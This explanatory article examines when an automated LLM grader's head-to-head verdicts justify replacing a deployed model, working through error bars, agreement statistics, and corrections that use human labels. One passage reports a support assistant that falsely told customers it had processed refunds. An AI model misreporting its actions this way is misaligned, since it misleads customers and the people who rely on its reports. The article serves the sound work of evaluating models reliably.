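# When to trust an automated grader's verdict enough to replace a deployed model

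## The decision to replace a model, and the grader that informs it

Companies that build products on large language models have to choose which model answers their users, and choose again whenever a newer or cheaper one comes out. The current model is the incumbent, and its proposed replacement is the candidate. Before switching, a team usually runs both on the same stored prompts and compares the answers, which is called offline evaluation because no real users take part. Reading hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so many teams have another language model, here called the grader, do it instead. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The team must then decide how good the grader's evidence has to be before it replaces the incumbent.

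Much of the appeal of automated grading is its speed. According to Anthropic's January 2026 engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, teams without automated tests face weeks of testing when a stronger model appears, while competitors with them can upgrade in days.

An imaginary company has a support assistant that answers customers' questions about orders, refunds and account settings. Its team has a grader and 400 prompts from past conversations, each with an answer from the incumbent model and one from the candidate. The team can replace the incumbent, keep it, or gather more evidence, such as more prompts, human verdicts on some of the answers, or a trial on live customers. Switching to a worse model does visible harm, and the team pays for the engineering work twice if it has to switch back. Keeping the incumbent when the candidate is better also does harm, but this is harder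 to notice because customers don't complain about better answers they never received. Gathering more evidence costs money and delays the decision.

### Single scores and head-to-head comparisons

In the simpler form of grading, the grader sees one prompt and one answer and returns a score. A typical instruction, printed in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), is to give a whole number from 0 to 100 that reflects helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, with no explanation. Other teams ask only for pass or fail. The team then compares the two models' averages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt, which removes the difficulty that a prompt poses for any model. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance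 of the estimated difference by a third.

A grader's absolute score means little on its own. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that several graders given the same instructions and inputs produced different absolute rates, so the developers of the support agent it describes compare candidates only under the same grader.

In a head-to-head comparison, the grader sees both answers to a prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Graders can favour an answer because of its position, so Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025) ran each pair twice, with the order reversed, and combined the results. The candidate's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The team should decide how to count ties before it sees the verdicts, because the choice changes the win rate. With 180 wins, 140 losses and 80 ties, counting each tie as half a win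 gives 55%, and dropping the ties gives just over 56%.

Head-to-head grading picks up small differences, which is both its attraction and its weakness. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well and differed only in style. Their four graders declared a tie in 2% to 7% of the head-to-head comparisons. When the same graders scored the answers one at a time, they gave the two identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. A "win" can therefore come from two equally good answers, with something other than quality deciding between them. (Whether such tastes cancel out over a whole comparison is a separate dispute.)

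### Where the verdict enters a release

Published release procedures differ a good deal in how much they let a grader decide. Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML*, describe one for banks' fraud and anti-money-laundering work, where models extract risk factors and write case summaries for investigators. It has six stages:

1. Investigators settle the right output for a sample of cases.
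2. Automatic checks look for hard failures such as invalid formatting, missing fields or prohibited content.
3. Text-similarity measures compare outputs with a reference answer, where one exists.
4. A panel of graders scores the outputs against a rubric that investigators wrote.
5. The team promotes the candidate or rolls it back.
6. Monitoring continues after deployment, on a copy of live traffic or a small share of it.

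For narrative tasks with no single right answer, Naik and colleagues prefer comparing a new model directly with the deployed one to giving it an absolute score. They also compare the graders' verdicts with human ones and check that the verdicts stay the same when the answers are reordered or the models' names are hidden. If the graders disagree or report low confidence, a person reviews the case. The procedure is sensible in principle, but the paper's experiments mostly measure serving speed and cost, so they don't show how often it would approve a worse model.

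Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, does report a run of decisions, 38 of them over four weeks, on a marketing assistant still in development. The gate promotes a build if it meets five thresholds:

| What the gate measures | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | at least 80% |
| Research conversations that keep their context | at least 90% |
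| Safety tests passed | at least 95% |
| Answers needing a source that cite one | at least 80% |
| Time within which 95% of responses arrive | under 15 seconds |

The gate holds a build that narrowly misses a threshold so that engineers can examine it, and rolls back one that falls below 70% of a target. It promoted 36 builds, rolled back two and held none. In both of the builds it rolled back, only half of the answers that needed a source cited one.

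Those decisions rested on automatic checks and used no grader. Maiorano separately used a grader to judge 60 stored cases, and it agreed with the gate on 63% of them, not much more than expected by chance. Neither could have replaced the other, because each caught faults that the other missed. The grader accepted 13 of the 20 cases that the gate had failed. In nine of those 13, the only fault was slowness, which does not show in the text of an answer. The grader also rejected nine of the 40 cases that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features and truncated replies.

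*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built for an Italian consulting firm, that uses a grader's verdicts to help decide whether clients should release new versions of assistants that answer from retrieved documents. The grader scores, among other things, whether the documents support the answer. The gate returns one of four results: promote, manual review, block, or not evaluable. If the grader's reply is garbled, the case goes to a person and the reply never counts as a score. The gate also estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than three percentage points below the current version's. It blocks the release at a probability of 80% and by default asks for human review at 50%. Before any of this can influence a decision, the firm must check the grader against human labels from the client's own field, using at least 100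 cases for a serious validation.

In published accounts of support assistants, the grader tends only to help decide which model gets a trial. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, developers use graders to choose a candidate, which then enters an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns real users to one model or the other. The bank Nubank also validates models in production after grading them offline, according to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026). OpenAI reports that the software company Intercom puts each new OpenAI model through offline tests and live A/B trials before deployment. A mistake in choosing a model for a trial does much less harm than a mistake about which model serves everyone.

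### 224 wins out of 400

Suppose the invented company's grader compares the two answers to each of the 400 prompts and picks the candidate's answer on 224, with no ties. The candidate's win rate is 56%.

A different 400 prompts would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from its true value because the sample is limited. For a share *p* of *n* independent comparisons, the formula Miller gives is

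standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

which here is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 51% to 61%. The 95% describes the method: if the team drew fresh prompts many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the win rate that this grader would give over all such prompts.

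The team would understandably want to switch. The whole interval lies above 50%. If the grader had chosen between the models at random, with equal odds, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur less than one time in fifty. The result took only an afternoon to get, and the candidate may well be cheaper or faster too.

The interval describes random error, which more prompts reduce. Four times as many prompts halve the standard error, so with 1,600 prompts the same 56% would have an interval from roughly 53.6% to 58.4%. On a small test, a worse model can often pass by chance. Zeloni and colleagues simulated candidates whose true pass rate had dropped by five points, and tested a simple rule that promotes any candidate scoring no more than three points below the incumbent. The rule promoted 42% of the worsened candidates with 20 test cases, and still promoted 29% with 200.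 Their own gate, on its stricter setting, promoted 33% with 20 cases and 22% with 200. The simulation drew passes and failures directly, without a grader, so these mistakes came only from random sampling.

### The error that more prompts do not reduce

A grader can also be wrong in a consistent direction. To detect this, the team needs human labels, which are people's verdicts on the same answers, used as the standard for judging the grader. Sensitivity is how often the grader returns yes when the human label is yes. Specificity is how often it returns no when the human label is no. Grader bias is the gap between the grader's average score and the average human score.

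*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that marks answers as correct or incorrect with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It therefore passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If half of a model's answers are correct, the grader reports 60%, and if 90% are correct, it reports 84%. The reported figure is too high when the true figure is below 75%, too low when it is above 75%, and accurate only at 75%.

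The same arithmetic applies to a head-to-head comparison if "yes" means that the candidate's answer is better. Suppose the support team's grader has those error rates and people would prefer the candidate's answer on only 43% of prompts. In every 100 comparisons, the grader would correctly give the candidate about 39 wins and wrongly give it another 17. The total is the 56% that the team observed, even though people like the candidate less than the incumbent. With 40,000 prompts, the interval would narrow to between 55.5% and 56.5%, and its center would still be 13 points above the human figure. Nothing suggests that the company's grader is this poor, but the team can't rule it out from the 400 verdicts alone, because they include no human labels.

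The choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add an error of their own. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three graders judge 4,676 head-to-head matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, under five wordings of the instructions. Messing then checked how often the ordinary 95% interval, built from one grader and one wording, contained the average over all fifteen combinations. It did reasonably well with samples of 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained the average only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around the result from a single grader and wording. The average came from graders' verdicts rather than people's, so the test shows this error without measuring whether the graders are right.

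### What the interval leaves open

An interval can account for chance in the draw of test prompts, the sample of human labels, repeated runs of the grader, or some mixture, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that reports state which. The support team's interval covers only the draw of prompts and treats every prompt as independent. If many of the 400 prompts came from the same few conversations, the interval is too narrow. Miller found that allowing for such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test, where many questions share a passage. The interval also doesn't account for any difference between last month's prompts and the ones customers will send next month.

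A win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win. A slightly warmer greeting counts for as much as a correct refund amount, and the 176 losses could include a few answers that do serious damage. *Why not just ship it* describes a version of Fin, Intercom's support assistant, that started telling customers it had already processed their refunds, which it had no means of doing. A grader built to detect such fabrications showed a sharp rise in them, and the team blocked the release. The team needed about two months to produce a version that resolved more queries and fabricated less than the one it had started with. A win rate based on general preference might not have exposed the problem.

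Even a true 56% may not justify the switching cost, which is the engineering work, retesting and disruption to users that come with replacing a model, whether or not quality improves.

People disagree over which of these gaps matters most, and there are roughly five views. Some would let the grader decide once it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. Statisticians tend to reply that even a good grader's raw score is biased, and that the team must correct it with a sample of human labels before relying on it. A third view, borrowed from decision theory, is that the evidence a team needs depends on how bad a wrong switch would be compared with a missed improvement. Those who run live experiments doubt that stored prompts can settle the matter, and would leave the final decision to an A/B test on real users. Others hold that certain faults, such as a false promise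 of a refund, should block a release however many comparisons the candidate wins.

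## The view that a grader may decide once it agrees with people

People who label answers disagree. Two experienced support agents comparing the same two replies to a refund request will sometimes prefer different ones, and neither is obviously mistaken. A company that pays people to compare models accepts this, and asks only that each labeller be about as reliable as the rest. Defenders of automated grading see no reason to hold a language model to a higher standard. If the grader's verdicts match people's as often as people's match each other's, using it in place of a person should reduce accuracy little or not at all, and the team can afford hundreds of verdicts instead of fifty. On this view, the support team should trust the grader's 56% as much as a 56% from human labellers.

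### The MT-Bench result

Much of the early evidence came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers, as did OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 picked the same answer as a person 85% of the time, while two people picked the same answer 81% of the time.

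When a labeller disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the labeller its judgment. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. So some of the grader's apparent errors may have been the labellers' errors, although people can also give up a sound opinion after reading a fluent explanation.

The 85% figure excludes ties, and GPT-4's verdict counts as a tie whenever reversing the order of the answers changed it. This excludes over a third of the votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, as the view requires, but both rates are lower than in the first pair of figures.

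Agreement also rose with the difference between the two models, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart. A team replacing one good model with another will usually be near the bottom of that range.

### A test for replacing a human labeller

Zheng and colleagues compared percentages but gave no rule for how close they must be. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides one. Its test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 labelled examples, and gives a yes-or-no result.

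1. Leave out one person. On each example, measure how well that person's label matches the other people's labels, and how well the grader's label matches them.
2. Find the share of examples on which the grader does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the grader. An equal match counts towards both.
3. Subtract the grader's share from the person's. The grader "wins" against this person if the difference is below a fixed allowance, written ε, by more than chance would explain. The allowance credits the grader for being cheaper and faster.
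4. Repeat this for every person, with a stricter threshold for significance, because several tests give the grader several chances of a lucky win.
5. Accept the grader if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three of the company's support agents label the same 100 of the 400 comparisons. All three agree on 71, and two outvote the third on the other 29, so a pair of agents agrees on about 81% of the comparisons on average. The grader matches the majority label on 85 of the 100.

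Suppose that, with the first agent left out, the grader does at least as well as that agent on 91 comparisons, and the agent does at least as well as the grader on 92. The agent is ahead by one percentage point, with a standard error of about four. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 20 points when the labellers are experts, 15 when they are skilled, and 10 when they are crowd workers. The agent's one-point lead is more than four standard errors below the 20-point allowance, so the grader easily wins against this agent. If the figures for the other two agents are similar, the grader passes the test.

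With an allowance of five points, the same labels would not be enough, because one point is only about one standard error below five. The allowance mattered just as much in the published experiments by Calderon and colleagues, where almost every model passed on almost every dataset with an allowance above 30 points, and almost every model failed with one below five. A generous allowance makes sense for a large labelling job that would otherwise take experts months, but it is harder to defend when the grader has to separate two models that may be only a few points apart.

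At the recommended allowances, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. In the results from the paper's first version, the exception was MT-Bench, the benchmark previously used to argue for human-level agreement. The best grader there beat only one in three experts. This is limited evidence against graders, because the models date from 2024 and each comparison had about two human labels on average, so "the other people" was often a single person. Results also varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, the graders passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

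The original test suits a fixed group of people who all label the same examples, which support staff labeling a few conversations between calls can rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it to cases where the labelers vary from example to example. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each example, replaces one with the grader's, and checks for non-inferiority, meaning that agreement within the mixed panel is at most a set margin lower than within the all-human panel. About 100 examples are often enough. On real data, language models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

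Both tests measure whether the grader could replace one person on a panel, but the support team has used it to replace the whole panel. When several people label, one may prefer long answers and another short ones, and their preferences partly cancel out. A single grader applies the same preferences to all 400 comparisons.

### Letting the grader abstain

A grader can withhold its verdict when it is unsure. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), the grader estimates its confidence in each verdict and gives only those it is confident enough about. The user chooses a level of agreement with people, and the method guarantees that level on the cases the grader judges. A cheap model judges first and passes the cases it is unsure of to a stronger one, which saves money. On a sample from Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than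 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the cases, even with small models such as Mistral-7B among the graders.

Letting the grader abstain is an improvement for a team that can send the remaining cases to people. If the team drops those cases instead, it can introduce a new bias into the comparison. Suppose the support team's grader abstains on 80 of the 400 prompts and prefers the candidate on 180 of the other 320, which is again 56%. The 80 hard cases may be mostly disputed refunds, which the incumbent may handle better. If people would prefer the incumbent on 60 of them, the candidate wins only 200 of the 400 and has no lead, even if the grader was right about all the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) make the general point in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that abstaining adds a bias of its own if it is related to how well the evaluated model performs.

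### Agreement by luck

Two labellers who choose at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, discounts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each labeller uses each verdict. Suppose people pass 90 of 100 support answers, the grader also passes 90, and they agree on 84. If each had passed 90% at random, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), about 0.11. The 84 agreements are 82 answers that both passed and two that both rejected, so the grader caught only two of the ten that people rejected.

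In a head-to-head comparison where people split about evenly, chance agreement is close to 50%, so the support team's 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.70. The same 85% can come from a useful grader or a nearly useless one, depending on how much agreement chance alone would produce.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google gave similar advice in October 2026. A lenient grader can look accurate when most test answers are good, so Google recommends chance-corrected measures of agreement with experts. It also advises teams to grade the same output several times to see whether the scores are stable, to give separate criteria to separate graders, and to compare the verdicts of at least two models.

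It is worth checking whether a grader repeats its own verdicts and whether it agrees with other graders, but neither check can replace human labels. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude agreed with each other on 95% of Chatbot Arena comparisons, excluding ties, but agreed with people on only 87% and 84% respectively. The two graders seem to share some of their disagreements with people, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that the small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when a comparison was repeated, yet favoured one of the two answer positions so strongly that answers there won about 69% of the time.

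That finding comes from a study of 21 graders from nine providers, which ran in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, the graders' raw agreement with people was between 79% and 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between the two measures ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points.

Chance agreement can't explain all of the gap that Norman and colleagues attribute to it. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), and they put chance agreement at about one third. By their formula, 83% raw agreement would then give a kappa of about 0.75. But the 83% excludes comparisons that people called ties, while the kappas probably include them. Zheng and colleagues reported 66% agreement with ties included, which gives a kappa of 0.49, within the range Norman and colleagues found. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from including ties.

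The low kappas don't refute the view either, because graders are being compared with people, and people also score low on this measure. Calderon and colleagues report a kappa of 0.49 among the human experts on the 120 MT-Bench comparisons in their test, using a version of the statistic for more than two labellers. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but the graders appear about as good as the experts at a task on which experts often disagree.

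Norman and colleagues also found that a grader can rank high on one benchmark and low on another, which is more troubling for a team that picks its grader from a published ranking. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct verdicts. Kappas on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The researchers switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so some graders might do better in ordinary use. If agreement carries over this badly between two public benchmarks, the support team can't assume it carries over to refund requests and has to measure it on its own prompts.

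### Disagreements that favour one side

The support team's win rate depends on which model benefits when the grader and people disagree, but neither raw agreement nor kappa measures this.

There are two kinds of disagreement in a head-to-head comparison. In a false win, the grader prefers the candidate and people prefer the incumbent. In a false loss, it is the other way round. If *r* is the agreement rate, then

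share of false wins + share of false losses = 1 − *r*

grader bias = share of false wins − share of false losses

The bias is zero if false wins and false losses are equally common, 1 − *r* if every disagreement is a false win, and −(1 − *r*) if every disagreement is a false loss. Dorner and colleagues prove that both extremes are possible unless the model's true score is too high or too low to allow them.

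With 85% agreement, the 56% win rate that the support team's grader gave the candidate is compatible with a human win rate anywhere from 41% to 71%, before allowing for sampling error. Agreement would have to be above 94% to guarantee, from agreement alone, that people prefer the candidate. The team's own agents agree with one another only 81% of the time, so a grader that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other would still fall far short of 94%.

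The problem is worse when the grader scores each model separately, because it may score one too high and the other too low. The two errors then add up, and the ranking is certain only if the models' true scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − *r*). With 95% agreement, that means ten points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that agreement would have to exceed 99% for every model in the comparison, unless the team can make further assumptions about the errors. They also point out that agreement can change with the model. A grader that the team checked only on the incumbent's answers may do worse on the candidate's.

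Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which a weaker grader ranks two models in reverse order. Suppose the models must decide, for each of 100 tickets, whether a customer is entitled to a refund. The grader works out its own yes-or-no answer and marks a model correct when their answers match. The grader is right on 80 tickets. Both models are right on those 80 and on some of the other 20.

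| | Tickets answered correctly | Tickets the grader marks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 85 | 95 |
| Candidate | 95 | 85 |

The incumbent gets 15 tickets wrong. The grader also gets those 15 wrong, and because there are only two possible answers, it gives the same wrong answers and marks the incumbent correct. The candidate shares only five of the grader's mistakes. Each time a model corrects a mistake that the grader still makes, the model's true score rises by one and its reported score falls by one.

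The proof requires that each question have two possible answers and that the models be right wherever the grader is right. The effect is milder in practice. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to mark ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Llama's own accuracy on the exam was 79%. The order of the models changed a great deal but did not reverse completely.

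### What defenders can reply

These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show that they are common. A grader that agrees with people 85% of the time has a bias of 15 points only if every disagreement favours the same model. If the errors are random and unrelated to which model wrote the answer, even a poor grader can rank models correctly. Dorner and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated grader that gave the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, yet kept the models in almost the same order. Such errors pull a win rate towards 50% but not past it. Suppose the support team's grader gets 15% of comparisons wrong, whichever model people prefer. The observed 56% would then correspond to a human win rate of about 59%, so the candidate would be better than it looks.

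Real graders seem to fall somewhere between. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges*, compared 13 graders on answers from nine models and found that only the largest and best aligned reasonably well with people. Even their scores differed from human scores by up to five points. That is much less than the worst case, but it is nearly as large as the six points by which the support team's candidate clears 50%. (An error that raised both models' scores equally would do no harm to the ranking.)

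Defenders can also say that the most worrying examples ask the grader to solve the problem itself, and that checking an answer is often easier. A grader given the company's refund policy can check a reply against it without being a better support agent than the model that wrote the reply. Dorner and colleagues exempt such tasks from their separate limit on how many human labels a grader can save. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models*, tested 37 general-purpose models on tasks such as spotting personal information or content that could damage a brand. They call graders a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security assessments. But one person supplied all their labels, so the study can't show whether the graders match people as well as people match one another.

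The reply about easy tasks is convincing for narrow checks with a clear standard. It helps less with the support team's question about which of two decent answers is better overall. For that question, a grader should have no part in the decision unless it matches the agents about as well as they match each other. But this agreement isn't enough to settle the decision, because it doesn't measure the direction of the grader's errors.

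The team already has some evidence on that direction. Its agents labelled 100 comparisons, and the grader disagreed with the majority on 15. If eight of those verdicts favoured the candidate and seven the incumbent, the errors almost cancel. If 13 favoured the candidate and two the incumbent, the grader gave the candidate 11 wins too many, and correcting for the same error rate across all 400 comparisons would lower the 56% to 45%. The grader could pass the alternative annotator test in both cases, because the test measures only how often the labels match, not which model gains when they differ.

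## The view that a grader's score must be corrected with human labels

Many statisticians would have a team always count the grader's mistakes in each direction and adjust the win rate to match. They think nobody should report a grader's raw score alone, because it measures the grader's preferences instead of people's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore recommends that every report state whether its figures are raw or corrected, and by what method.

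Every correction needs a calibration set, a sample of cases that have both a human label and a grader's verdict. The main methods differ in what they estimate from it.

### Working back from the grader's error rates

Epidemiologists had the same problem with screening tests, which miss some cases and flag some healthy people. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to correct for these errors when estimating how common a disease is. In a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Lee and colleagues apply the same correction to graders.

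Suppose the support team's agents label 200 comparisons from other past conversations, and the grader agrees with the human labels on 75% of them, compared with 85% of the first 100.

| | Grader prefers candidate | Grader prefers incumbent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer candidate | 83 | 21 | 104 |
| People prefer incumbent | 29 | 67 | 96 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

The grader's sensitivity is 83/104, or 0.80, and its specificity is 67/96, or 0.70.

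Write θ for the share of prompts on which people prefer the candidate, *p* for the share on which the grader does, and *Se* and *Sp* for sensitivity and specificity. The grader picks the candidate either because people prefer it and the grader gets this right, or because people prefer the incumbent and the grader gets this wrong. Adding the two gives

*p* = θ × *Se* + (1 − θ) × (1 − *Sp*)

and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

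θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

The numerator is the grader's win rate of 0.56 minus 0.30, because this grader would pick the candidate in 30% of comparisons even if people never preferred it. That leaves 0.26. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the difference between how often the grader picks the candidate when people do (80%) and when they don't (30%). Here J is 0.50, so when the human win rate rises by one point, the grader's win rate rises by only half a point. Dividing by J corrects for this and gives a win rate of 0.26 / 0.50, or 52%.

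The division also magnifies every error in the ingredients. The formula that Lee and colleagues give for the variance of the corrected figure is

variance = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

The first term is the ordinary error from grading only *n* = 400 prompts. The second is the error from estimating specificity on only the *m*₀ = 96 comparisons where people preferred the incumbent. It includes a factor of (1 − θ)² because an error in specificity affects only prompts where people prefer the incumbent. The third is the corresponding error for sensitivity, which the team estimated on *m*₁ = 104 comparisons.

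For the support team, the three terms are about 0.00062, 0.00050 and 0.00042. Dividing their sum by J² (0.25) quadruples it. The standard error is then nearly 8 points, and the 95% interval is 52% plus or minus about 15 points. Grading more prompts shrinks only the first term, so the margin would still be about 12 points even with unlimited prompts.

The method extends to more than two verdicts. A team that treats ties as a third verdict needs a three-by-three table of how often the grader gives each verdict for each human label. Lee and colleagues tried a six-grade version on 1,000 simulated paper reviews with a grader that overused the middle grades. The grader gave about 312 "weak accepts" when the true number was 250, and the correction lowered the estimate to about 265. Larger tables need more labels because the team has to estimate every cell.

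### Adding the average gap between people and the grader

Prediction-powered inference also uses the calibration set's direct evidence of how often people prefer the candidate, which the Rogan–Gladen correction leaves out. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions, in fields such as astronomy and protein research. Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about how the predictions arise.

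Suppose the agents instead label 200 of the team's own 400 comparisons, drawn at random, and get the same counts as before. The team then takes these steps:

1. Average the grader's verdicts over all 400 prompts, which gives 56%.
2. On the labelled 200, subtract the grader's win rate from the human one. This is 52% − 56%, or −4 points.
3. Add the gap to the average, which gives 52%.

If the grader favours the candidate, it does so on the labelled prompts too, and the subtraction removes the excess. But a poor grader adds noise, and the result can then be less precise than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by putting a weight on the grader's contribution. In the support team's case the estimate becomes

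human win rate on the labelled 200 + weight × (grader's win rate on all 400 − grader's win rate on the labelled 200)

A weight of 1 gives the unweighted method, and a weight of 0 gives an estimate from the human labels alone. The part in brackets averages to zero over repeated random draws, however inaccurate the grader is, so any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The team can therefore choose the weight that gives the smallest variance.

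The best weight depends on how well a grader's verdict predicts the human one. In the labelled comparisons, people preferred the candidate in 74% of cases where the grader did and in 24% of cases where it didn't. The best weight is the difference, about 0.5. If a grader's verdicts are unrelated to people's, the difference is zero and the method uses only the human labels.

The grader's scores can show whether the labelled prompts happen to favour the candidate. Suppose the grader had preferred the candidate on 60% of the labelled prompts but only 56% of all 400. The labelled half would then probably contain more than its share of prompts that suit the candidate, so the method would lower the human figure by two points, half the difference. In the team's actual counts both figures are 56%, so no adjustment is needed and every method gives 52%.

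The methods differ in their margins of error, and these depend on whether the labelled comparisons are among the 400.

| Method | Margin with 200 labels on other prompts | Margin with 200 of the 400 labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±15.4 points | ±9.7 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | ±8.4 | ±6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | ±6.3 | ±6.5 |

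Rogan–Gladen has the widest margin in both columns because it uses all 200 labels to measure the grader, ignores what they show about the candidate, and then doubles the remaining error by dividing by J. Its margin is smaller in the second column because chance errors in the grader's win rate and in its estimated error rates partly cancel when they come from the same prompts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with separate samples and an imperfect grader, Rogan–Gladen always has a larger variance than even the unweighted method once the samples are large. It also proves that for yes-or-no verdicts no standard method beats the weighted one.

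The problem gets much worse with a weaker grader. In one case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Mistral Large graded another model's answers to biology questions with a J of only 0.09, and the Rogan–Gladen interval for the graded model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. The weighted method degrades more gradually because its weight shrinks with J. The paper recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J, each with an interval, and making a weaker claim when J is low.

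The support team's best estimate is now 52%, with an interval from about 45% to 59%. The raw interval lay entirely above 50% and this one does not, so the evidence that people prefer the candidate has gone. Nearly all of what remains comes from the agents. For the weighted method, Chen and colleagues' results imply that

variance = (variance from human labels alone) × (1 − share of prompts without a human label × ρ²)

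where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. The team's ρ is about 0.5 and half its prompts have no label, so the grader reduces the variance by about 13%. Another 29 human labels would have done the same.

### Results on simulated and real comparisons

Lee and colleagues first tested their correction on simulated data, with a grader whose sensitivity was 90% and specificity 70%. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 values of the model's true accuracy, from 0% to 100%, and each simulation had 1,000 graded answers and 200 human-labelled ones. The usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few values where the grader's false positives and false negatives offset each other. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every value.

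They then turned to human votes from Chatbot Arena. For each of six older models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1, they estimated how often people preferred its answer to an opponent's. GPT-4.1-mini was the grader, and a random tenth of the votes served as the calibration set. Over 100 random splits, the grader's raw win rates were wrong for all six models, while the corrected rates were close to the true ones on average. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals that wide can separate GPT-4, which won 85% of its comparisons, from LLaMA-13B, which won 21%, but not two models a few points apart.

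With other graders, the researchers also checked how often the estimates put all six models in the right order.

| Grader | Order right with raw scores | Order right with corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes for calibration | 61% | 75% |

In the third row, correcting GPT-4.1's scores with a small set of human labels made the ranking of models worse. The raw scores already ranked the models well, and estimating the grader's error rates from so few labels added more error than the correction removed. With more labels, the result reversed. Epidemiologists have known since at least 2003 that a Rogan–Gladen estimate can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw figure. A team still needs the labels, because without them it can't tell whether its grader behaves like GPT-4.1 or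 like Gemini 3 Flash.

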